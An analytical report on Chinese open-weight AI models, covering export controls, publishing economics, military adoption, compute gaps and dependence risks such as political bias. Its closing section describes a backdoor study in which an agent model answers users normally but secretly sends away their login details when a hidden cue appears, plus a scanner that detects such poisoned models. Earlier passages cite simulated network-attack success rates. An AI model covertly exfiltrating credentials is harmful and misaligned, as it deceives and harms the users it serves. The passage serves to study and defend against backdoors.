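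Other companies publish too, so the real effect should be smaller unless they all slow down at once. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its chips. Triolo thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether those systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Laboratories can also work around a shortage of computing power. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

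It is too early to measure these effects. The reports of delays come from unnamed sources, the US government will decide licences case by case, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cut-off. But Washington can affect the supply of chips more than anything else that keeps Chinese laboratories close behind, and a six-month delay would be as long as their entire lag on many tests.

### Why a trailing company gives its models away

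Lambert, who has followed the Chinese laboratories for years, thinks most of them want to build the most capable model they can, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. A company that has spent heavily on a model would normally want to sell it, but these laboratories published theirs at first because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially in Silicon Valley. DeepSeek's success then made publishing look like a good strategy. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) found that Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly credited DeepSeek's example for their own decision to publish.

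*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic analysis, treats publishing a model as a trade-off between growth and immediate revenue. The developer earns less from selling access now, but its profits can rise later because outsiders improve the model and build it into their products. A leading developer would give up a lot of revenue by publishing, because customers who want the best model have nowhere else to go. A follower has less to lose, because customers have less reason to pay for its closed model when they can rent a better one.

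Whether a company publishes its models also depends on whether it can make money elsewhere. *Open Sourcing GPTs* finds that profit-making organisations are 14 to 18% less likely than others to publish a model, but that big technology companies are 20% more likely to do so than other profit-making ones. Alibaba, for instance, can publish Qwen and earn money from the cloud computing that customers use to run it, while Moonshot has no such business.

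A shortage of chips strengthens the case for publishing. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes openness as a possible response to competitors or to limits on a company's own production, and Chinese laboratories face both. Within days of launching K2 in 2025, Moonshot acknowledged its service was running very slowly. American hosting companies could buy chips Moonshot couldn't, so they could serve K2 to customers Moonshot would otherwise have lost.

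Outside developers do improve open models, but their contributions probably matter less at the frontier. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared official models with versions that other developers had fine-tuned. In every size class, the best fine-tuned versions repeatedly equalled or beat the originals. The improvement was largest for small models and shrank as models grew, so volunteers are unlikely to add much to a model as large as Moonshot's K3.

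### Pressure on prices

Publishing can also hurt a competitor. Anyone with enough chips can offer a published model, and competition between hosts keeps the price close to the cost of running it. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI development. Lambert agrees, saying that open-weight models leave the leading laboratories with less profit to reinvest and lower investors' expectations of those laboratories. He doesn't think the effect is strong enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

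The price gap has narrowed since R1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. K3 cost $15 and Claude Fable 5 cost $50, but K3 used many tokens to reach its answers. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that running a standard set of tests on K3 cost 57% less than on Fable 5 and 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

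Investors seem to have thought K3 threatened other Chinese laboratories most. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, Z.ai's shares fell by 35% and MiniMax's by 17%, while futures tied to Anthropic fell by 2% and those tied to OpenAI by 5%. Taboga suggests that the American companies had more protection, such as loyal customers, better products and enough machines to serve everyone. He warns against attributing the falls to K3 alone, since chip stocks were dropping and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Still, the price changes give little support to the idea that China can bankrupt the American laboratories by giving models away. Use of closed models also kept growing after R1.

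### Sanctions and openness

Open models also benefit a country under sanctions because no foreign government can switch them off. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese policy documents associate openness with technological self-reliance, as well as with common standards and a larger community of developers.

Jin and colleagues examined whether American restrictions pushed developers towards open models by counting "forks" on GitHub, which are copies of a project's code that developers make to change it. Weekly forks rose around major American policy announcements, by 0.143 per repository for language-model projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest when the United States restricted advanced computing power.

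That is suggestive, but a fork takes one click, and other events could have caused some of the increase. It also shows what developers chose to use, not why Moonshot or DeepSeek published. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) traces China's official support for open-source AI back to at least 2017, five years before the United States restricted the most powerful chips. The controls probably strengthened a policy that already existed.

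DeepSeek learned to economise, published R1, and inspired other Chinese companies to publish models that spread widely abroad. In 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a restricted chip, and loosened the limits on the better H200, but officials also considered a trade blacklist for several Chinese laboratories. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, and the rule on remote access followed in November. Moonshot has since scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, stepped up its search for computing power in Europe, and made plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

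The new rule may make Chinese models less capable but more freely available. A company with fewer chips will train more slowly, but it will also have more trouble serving its own customers, which gives it more reason to let others host its models.

### Whether publication will last

Xi Jinping gave Chinese openness its most prominent endorsement on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled K3, when he urged an audience in Shanghai to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). Lambert knew of no earlier public comment on open-source AI from a senior Chinese leader, and took the timing as a sign that Beijing saw little danger in current models. But Xi also said that AI must always remain under human control (ECNS, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026), which leaves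 room for Beijing to restrict models it comes to consider dangerous.

Three months later his government drafted rules that could do this. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. A company would need a licence to export the weights of any model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 calculations to train, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the calculation threshold, but that four, including K3, had passed the parameter threshold. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

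The ministries say they don't want to stop publication. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson promises automatic licences for open-source releases and no controls on technology that is already public. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, asks whether this will amount to extra paperwork or a new way to control open models.

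So far the export rules look like paperwork. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, and within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedures for publishing models, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in early November. But the promised automatic licences were still only a proposal in mid-November, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm JT&N.

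The draft is much stricter about hacking. Colville reports that it would ban exports of AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading defences or escaping from test environments. JT&N suggests that the category may depend partly on whether a system is aimed at sensitive targets such as military networks, so a general-purpose model might be exempt. But if officials read the category broadly, Chinese laboratories could no longer publish models with the abilities that worry foreign governments most.

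The draft also makes selling access easier than publishing, because a Chinese company would need no export licence to let foreigners use even a restricted model through its own service. Commercial incentives may also come to favour selling access. A company loses little revenue by publishing models that are clearly second best, but it gives up more as they approach the frontier. Alibaba's reversals fit this explanation, though one company's choices don't prove it. It promised to publish Qwen3.8-Max just after Moonshot had unveiled the stronger K3, then kept its next flagship closed.

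### What would stop the supply

Alibaba's withdrawal alone would not end the supply of strong open models. More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish them, and so do some American companies. Even without the Chinese releases, Amazon's Ergo would have kept open models within half a year of the public frontier in early December 2026. This assumes that Amazon could have built Ergo without learning from the Chinese releases.

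Tighter chip controls would make new Chinese models less frequent and perhaps weaker, and better defences against distillation would delay them further. Neither would stop a laboratory from publishing whatever it managed to train. Companies could stop publishing if closed services earned them more revenue, but they would probably stop one at a time, and each one that did would leave more users for a competitor that kept publishing.

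Beijing could act on all its companies at once by refusing the licences it now promises to grant automatically. Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign of such a shift in December 2025, but thought a serious AI accident or a threat to national security could quickly cause one.

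## What near-equal models change in military strength

As long as somebody keeps publishing strong models, every army can get one that is a few months behind the best public one. But to benefit from it, an army also needs chips to run it, data to feed it, a secure network, people who know how to use it, and commanders willing to act on its output, so two states with the same model can gain very different amounts of military strength.

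### From weights to usable power

The first requirement is inference compute, meaning the chips and electricity that run a trained model. Kimi K3's recommended deployment takes at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computation. Almost any state could afford one such installation, but an army that wants a model to read every message it intercepts needs many. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, therefore treats getting the weights and being able to use them as separate events, and counts access to a model as demanding as K3 from the day a state has both the weights and whatever it needs to run them.

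How soon an army is ready also depends on whether it can carry out its preparations at the same time. Suppose it needs two months to get chips, three for security approval and six to train staff. It will be ready in six months if it can do all three at once, but in eleven if it must finish each before starting the next. That five-month difference is about as long as the whole lag between open and closed models.

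A general-purpose model also lacks current intelligence, such as the location of enemy ships. A military has to supply that from its own sensors and archives, and some militaries have better records than others. China's military has little recent combat experience. It hopes AI can make up for some of this, and its officers already use AI to simulate battles, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. American forces can learn from using AI in real operations. They used Anthropic's Claude during the war with Iran and in the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

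Secure networks can keep staff from using much of a good model's ability. An American official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that work that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, to an inbox or build agents on it. This is one person's complaint, and it seems to conflict with the War Department's claim that staff deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform in its first five months, though those agents may have been much simpler than commercial ones. But if the official is even roughly right, a poor installation slows work far more than using a model a few months older would.

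Approval also takes time. ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's unclassified tools in August 2026 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Newer AI companies say the military now takes less than three months to bring a supplier onto secret and top-secret networks, down from 18 months or more (Republic World, *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*).

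How quickly each military puts new models into service may matter more than the lag between the models. Suppose American models are six months ahead, and the Chinese army needs three months to put a new model into service. If the Pentagon also needs three months, American forces keep the six-month lead. If the Pentagon needs 18 months, they end up nine months behind.

Differences in staff and doctrine are harder to measure in months. Another official told Vincent that nobody on the team may submit work without running it through AI at least once, partly to force people to learn what the official called a different skill. How an army uses that skill depends on its doctrine. Georgetown University researchers whose work The Decoder describes found that American projects in AI-assisted decision-making concentrate on planning and managing forces. The Chinese army is also building systems to predict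 social unrest and manipulate how adversaries see events. The two armies would therefore use the same model for quite different work.

### The same model with ten times the chips

Suppose two states both run Kimi K3. One has 6,400 accelerators, enough to run 100 copies, and the other has 64,000, enough to run 1,000. Each wants to break into the same 100 computer networks within a day, and each attempt occupies one copy for the whole day. In the British and American tests in July, K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one run out of ten, so this example assumes that each attempt has a 10% chance of success.

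If two states use the same model to attack 100 networks, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the poorer state, which can try each network once, should get into about 10. The richer state can try each one ten times. Its chance of getting into any given network is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, so it should get into about 65, six and a half times as many.

A better model could have done the same for the poorer state. The two strongest closed models completed that simulated attack in six and seven runs out of ten, so 100 copies of either, each trying a different network once, would get into 60 or 70. On this task, having ten times the chips helps about as much as using one of the best closed models instead of K3. That doesn't hold for harder tasks. K3 never managed the most serious kind of browser exploit in the same tests, and if its true chance of success is zero, a thousand copies would all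 fail.

The example overstates what the richer state gains by running more copies. Copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, so ten attempts are less likely to include a success than ten independent ones, and real defenders would notice the failures. Ten test runs are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. But the example leaves out another benefit of having more chips, which is that their owner can let each copy work for longer. This made a large difference in Lyptus Research's tests.

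The real gap in computing power between the United States and China is close to the imaginary one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that the ratio would be roughly eleven to one if Washington tightened its chip controls.

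China's total AI computing capacity is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips rented abroad, and estimated a total equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s. A second ChinaTalk analysis reached nearly the same figure by estimating the workload of Chinese AI services. Both estimates rely heavily on guesswork, and ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten. The Chinese government's own figure for 2025, reported in Xataka's *China acaba de situarse segunda en capacidad de computación inteligente*, converts to roughly 1.6 million H100s. These figures put China's share between 9 and 16% of the world total of 17.1 million given in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

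Even the low figure is a lot of chips for an army that only wants to run models. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. If one H100-equivalent counts as one accelerator, Horinger could house more than 1,200 installations of K3. This conversion is crude because H100-equivalents measure calculation speed, and a model this size also needs a lot of memory. Still, the Chinese army could use K3 for the tasks it cares about most despite a shortage of chips. The shortage would limit how many tasks it could take on at once, unless Beijing took over machines that normally serve civilians.

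This also weakens a reassurance from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* describes 3,800 Chinese military procurement records on high-end chips and computing, about 500 of which show units seeking Nvidia hardware. A company spokesman answered that advanced AI systems usually take at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the records show. That is a fair point about training a leading model, but running a published one takes far fewer chips.

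### Who gains when a model is published

A state can use the best model its own companies will give it or the best model anyone has published, whichever is better. Suppose America's best model scores 100, China's best scores 90, and a third country with no laboratories of its own relies on an old published model that scores 50. If China publishes its model, the third country's score rises to 90 and the other scores don't change. If America publishes its model instead, all three countries have 100.

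When the follower publishes its model, everyone else gains access to at least that level of capability, but this does not narrow the follower's gap with the leader. The leader also gains a little, because its engineers can study the follower's open model more closely than the follower can study the leader's closed one.

Publicly available models don't set the limit on a state's capabilities, since its government may have access to better ones. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, before the public could, despite the administration's attempt to ban the company from government work.

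The leading state may refuse to use its rival's open models. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work. If Washington follows that advice, the American military will learn from Chinese releases but will have to get the models it installs elsewhere.

### What the two militaries have done with open models

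IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes Chinese military tenders collected by the same investigation. In October 2024 the military wanted Z.ai's GLM models for an office network, where it could adapt them for local use. In January 2026 it wanted servers for a command information system that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek. A notice in May required DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax's models to all work on an internal network with no internet connection. The military planned to use them to write software and build agents.

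The most aggressive notice, dated 10 July, specified DeepSeek for a cyber range (a practice network for hackers) and required "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Others are mundane. One from the same month was for using DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records.

Tenders show only what an army wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. Anthropic goes further and says the Chinese military is already procuring DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The Georgetown researchers, who read thousands of tenders from three years, also found some for drone swarms, ship tracking, target acquisition and deepfakes. Many of the tenders set short deadlines suited to quick, cheap experiments.

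Publishing the weights probably made little difference to any of this. Chinese companies could give them to their country's army privately, and the committees report that people associated with a military cyber-intelligence bureau visited Z.ai's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees have only "moderate confidence" that the visits amount to a channel between the bureau and the company, and they don't know what the visitors discussed. Publication probably helps most by letting any contractor or military institute start work without asking a laboratory's permission.

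Chinese military researchers have also trained domestic systems on the outputs of closed American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

A contract dispute with Anthropic led the American military to open-weight models. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and when talks failed, it declared the company a supply-chain risk. By then, Claude was part of Maven, Palantir's software for military planning and targeting. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, though some staff had been reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it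 was better than the alternatives.

In May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to put their AI on secret and more highly classified networks. Two of the agreements involve open models. Nvidia's centres on its Nemotron family, while the start-up Reflection had not yet released a model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called open source "a new effort here at the department". The announcement gave no dates, so it is evidence that the Pentagon planned to run open-weight models on classified networks, but only weak evidence that any were already running there.

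*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) gives the reasoning behind such a plan. A government that holds the weights can use the model on its own terms, whatever happens to the vendor's policies or finances. Grogan also believed in March that large-scale training had stopped giving companies a lasting advantage. The jumps of April 2026 contradict that belief, but his point about control still holds. However, an army that insists on holding the weights and cannot get them from a closed laboratory has to accept the open models' lag.

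### Anthropic's argument for a long lead

In July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic said its main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority. It called open weights irrelevant to this danger. The most dangerous model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

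The company's May paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American laboratory makes a jump like that of April 2026, China does not match it until 2029 or 2030. American defenders use the time to secure their networks, and the size of the lead deters aggression.

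In the other scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind, and China deploys them faster. Its military hackers get into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Democracies gain no security advantage from AI, even though they developed it first.

The claim that an early lead could be permanent is the ambitious part of the argument. Anthropic argues that models will speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, and will help build their own successors, so the lead will grow by itself. If that is right, the follower might never close a gap of even a few months, and Beijing would have even more reason to fear an American lead.

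The two documents also describe different dangers. The July statement is about China overtaking the United States. Anthropic says China cannot do this without American chips, and that distillation can bring it only to within a few months of the United States. In the May paper, China gains the advantage even with slightly weaker models, so the speed of adoption matters most, at least while the gap is small.

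### Ding's reply, and the case for adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacked the May paper in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He objects most to the claim that a regime can field a new capability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, the kind that change many industries at once, and found that all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons.

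Ding also looked up Anthropic's evidence for "weeks" and found a discussion of how quickly the two sides in Ukraine develop and test new equipment. He thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there. He cites an example from the AI industry, an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. They had to redefine their jobs, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad work. An army would have to make similar adjustments across its whole organisation.

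Ding also does not accept that China would adopt AI faster. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has strong cloud companies. In forthcoming research, he finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and personnel between civilian industry and the military.

Ding's history is strong evidence about how long institutions take to reorganise, but weaker evidence about how fast software spreads, because an army can copy it in an afternoon. Electrification needed power stations and new machines, whereas 1.3 million Pentagon staff used GenAI.mil within five months. Ding concedes that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development, but he gives this possibility little weight, and progress since he wrote in May has made it harder to set aside. Still, good use can take years even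 when access spreads in months. The official who needed four hours for 20 minutes' work was using GenAI.mil nine months after it opened.

Anthropic and Ding agree more than their tone suggests. Anthropic's paper says that a country could make up for weaker models by adopting AI better, but Anthropic and Ding disagree about which country that is. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) says Chinese policymakers care less about reaching human-level general AI than about putting AI to use, and the army's quick, cheap experiments suggest the same priority. Ding's figures should count for more than what Chinese leaders want because they measure what Chinese institutions have achieved, although his cloud figures cover businesses rather than the military.

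### Which uses a few months would change

Hacking is the military use most sensitive to a short lag. A software attack needs no factory, and whoever finds a flaw first can exploit it or repair it before the other side knows it exists. An intruder who gets into a network during a few months of superiority may still be there after the lead is gone. The House committees warn that a six-month gap is no longer a safe assumption in this field. Their evidence is GLM-5.3, which took five months to match Mythos Preview, so the gap has not collapsed. A software company can fix many flaws in five months, but that is much too short for an institution that takes years to replace its software.

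Sifting intelligence depends more on computing power than on having the newest model. A model from last spring can translate intercepted messages and pick out the interesting ones nearly as well as the newest, but a state with ten times the computing power can process ten times as many messages.

Drones and other weapons depend even less on frontier models. A drone has to carry its model on a small chip or rely on a radio link that the enemy can jam, and the models that fit on one chip are well behind the largest. Testing and producing a weapon takes longer than open models take to catch up with closed ones, and an army with more drones would usually be better off than one whose drones run a slightly newer model.

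Command and logistics mostly support Ding's argument. Commanders must decide how far to trust a model's advice, and supply officers must connect it to records that may be decades old. A lead of a few months makes little difference to such a project. Michael did worry, though, about an army that depends on one supplier which then falls behind, since a lag of a few months can grow while the army cannot switch.

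The effect on weapons research is the hardest to judge. A six-month lead in AI models doesn't produce a better missile in six months. But if each generation of models speeds up work on the next, as Anthropic expects, small leads in research could add up over several years to a military advantage that comparing today's models wouldn't reveal.

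## Depending on a rival's models

Ordinary American businesses also run Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation into the practice. The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

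A Chinese company that releases an open model can slant its answers, hide harmful behaviour in it, tighten the licence, withhold the next model or influence technical standards, but it cannot switch off copies already downloaded. There is good evidence for some of these powers and very little for others.

### Who uses Chinese models

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives figures from the committees' study of three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on machines in the United States. One is an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, though it counted any that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

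Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public found out only because an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Rio de Janeiro may be a similar case. Goniomma's *Washington pulls Claude's foreign plug* (2026) reports that engineers at the developer Nex-AGI accused the city of presenting a blend of Nex-AGI's model and Qwen as homegrown.

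Other developers include the name of the Chinese base model, Qwen, in the names of their own models. The Tokyo company ELYZA published ELYZA-Thinking-1.0-Qwen-32B, and the national programme AI Singapore published Qwen-SEA-LION-v4. AI Singapore has also built versions of SEA-LION on American models from Google and Meta. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes this mixing of bases in Southeast Asia as a deliberate hedge against dependence on either country.

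Nobody has a good measure of total use. The most quoted figure comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens requested by OpenRouter's American users in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, so the Chinese share was between 30 and 60%. OpenRouter's data may understate Chinese use because they exclude companies that run a model on their own machines. But they also exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, and a service for comparing models probably attracts customers who care about price, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

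Chinese models also accounted for 41% of a year's downloads on the leading site for open models. Downloads are a poor guide to use, since one company may download a model many times while another downloads it once and serves millions of people. More capable models also don't always get more downloads. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when CAISI tested it in late 2025, but it had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as OpenAI's gpt-oss had in the equivalent period.

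### Withholding the next model

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks a publisher's power comes mainly from its control over future releases. Airbnb can keep its old copy of Qwen, but a competitor with a newer model may offer better service. Beijing's draft export rules would give it a legal way to stop Chinese companies from publishing later models.

The harm from this would depend on how quickly users can switch. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Suppose open models improve by 4 points a month on some test, and a company needs six months to change supplier. If its Chinese supplier stops publishing, the company's model will be 24 points behind by the time it switches, but its software will keep working. If the company had relied on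 a closed service that shut down, it would have had no model for those six months.

Users also need something to switch to. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models. But eleven days after the report appeared, Amazon released Ergo, which scored only a little below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an American company that lost access to new Chinese models in December would have had a better alternative than the chairmen described.

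Sharma worries that switching will get harder, because customised models, software tools and trained engineers may accumulate around one family of Chinese models faster than its users can move away. She points to Ethiopia, which accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit in 2006 for a national network built by ZTE. The deal increased mobile subscriptions more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. Sharma calls the dependence on Chinese models shallow for now, because a ministry can still retrain on an American model in the next quarter.

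Licences also give a publisher some leverage. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Moonshot's revenue from selling access has reportedly tripled since K3's release. Meta's Llama licence also has a restrictive commercial clause. Such terms can raise costs for American hosts that comply with them, but they would do little to stop a foreign government, and the same is true of Meta's ban on military use.

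### Standards and the Shanghai organisation

Huawei's success in selling equipment gave it influence over its industry's rules. It holds the most patents declared essential to 5G, and it gained enough standing to propose a new internet architecture at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

In AI, the nearest equivalent is the connection between models and chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model that used an unfamiliar number format, which it said was for the next generation of Chinese chips. When its next major model came out in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day. If developers around the world design their software for such models, Chinese chips could become easier to sell abroad. But engineers can still move a Chinese model to American chips in days, so using one doesn't yet tie developers to Chinese chips.

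China also offers to help developing countries build AI skills. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan, and Sharma expects such programmes to tie engineers' skills to Chinese products. American companies run similar programmes.

The World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July 2026, gives this effort an institution. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it at the city's annual AI conference a year earlier. Sharma sees it and a Chinese action plan for global AI governance as diplomatic support for Chinese technology exports. The organisation could help China promote technical standards among governments that already use Chinese models. But it is less than five months old, and having its headquarters in Shanghai doesn't oblige any government to adopt those standards.

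American pressure can also outweigh the appeal of China's open models. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips. The government retracted the announcement within a day, after the United States objected.

### Slanted answers

Political bias in Chinese models is well documented. CAISI asks a model questions on sensitive subjects and counts how many Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had earlier found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models.

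The danger depends partly on the language in which the model is used. An English-speaking Airbnb guest asking about a refund is unlikely to encounter the bias, but a newspaper in Singapore that used such a model to summarise Chinese-language news would be much more exposed to it.

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, and the commerce secretary used the DeepSeek results to declare that American AI "dominates". But independent research supports the basic finding. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to look for slanted behaviour inside the model. Researchers take a base model, which has not yet learned to act as an assistant, and train it to reproduce the finished assistant's internal activity on harmless prompts. They then look for subjects on which the two still differ. Politically sensitive Chinese topics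 stood out more than any other group for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, but not at all for Meta's Llama 2. The method shows that training after the base stage changed how Qwen handled these subjects, but it cannot show what Alibaba intended.

The American government has since published less about its tests. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, complained in August 2026 that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship. Khanna (2026) pointed out that CAISI was supposed to do this research, and publish it where appropriate, under Trump's own AI Action Plan. CAISI set out to assess GLM-5.2's capabilities, security and safeguards, and did not mention censorship.

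It is less clear whether the bias survives when an American company builds on a Chinese model. The San Francisco company CTGT trained a new model for financial work on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. Each pair had one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that DeepSeek's model denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while CTGT's model said the evidence showed they had existed.

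*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues that found the opposite with an earlier model, DeepSeek R1, whose censorship carried over to models distilled from it. The training material may explain the difference, since a model trained mostly to price options has less opportunity to learn political censorship. CTGT tested only one pair of models and cannot say why the censorship disappeared. Its result is more encouraging for companies prepared to retrain and test a model than for those that use one unmodified.

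Political sensitivity may also affect non-political work. The American security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek R1 to write software and measured how often the code contained serious flaws. The company's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports a rate of 19% for plain requests and 27.2% when the testers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Lawfare adds that a Western open model had a rate of 16% on the plain requests, so R1 was only slightly worse in ordinary use. The extra flaws could harm a Tibetan organisation whether or not DeepSeek planned them, and they could easily be an accidental effect of training a model to treat certain groups as objectionable.

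### Hidden behaviour

A backdoor is behaviour that a developer trains into a model and that appears only in response to a particular cue. *SilentCall* (2026) showed that this is possible with the kind of open model that companies use as agents. The researchers trained one on pairs of conversations that differed only in whether an inconspicuous cue was present and whether the model secretly sent away login details. The finished agent gave users the same answers with or without the cue, but it also stole their credentials when the cue was present. Filtering suspicious requests would not have helped a defender who didn't know the cue.

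Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese laboratory has done this. Albergotti notes that officials worry about backdoors in Chinese models but that there is no solid evidence of one. Similarly, there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely anyone would be to find a backdoor. Microsoft has built a scanner that can detect backdoors even when the cue and the hidden behaviour are unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, though, and a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them.

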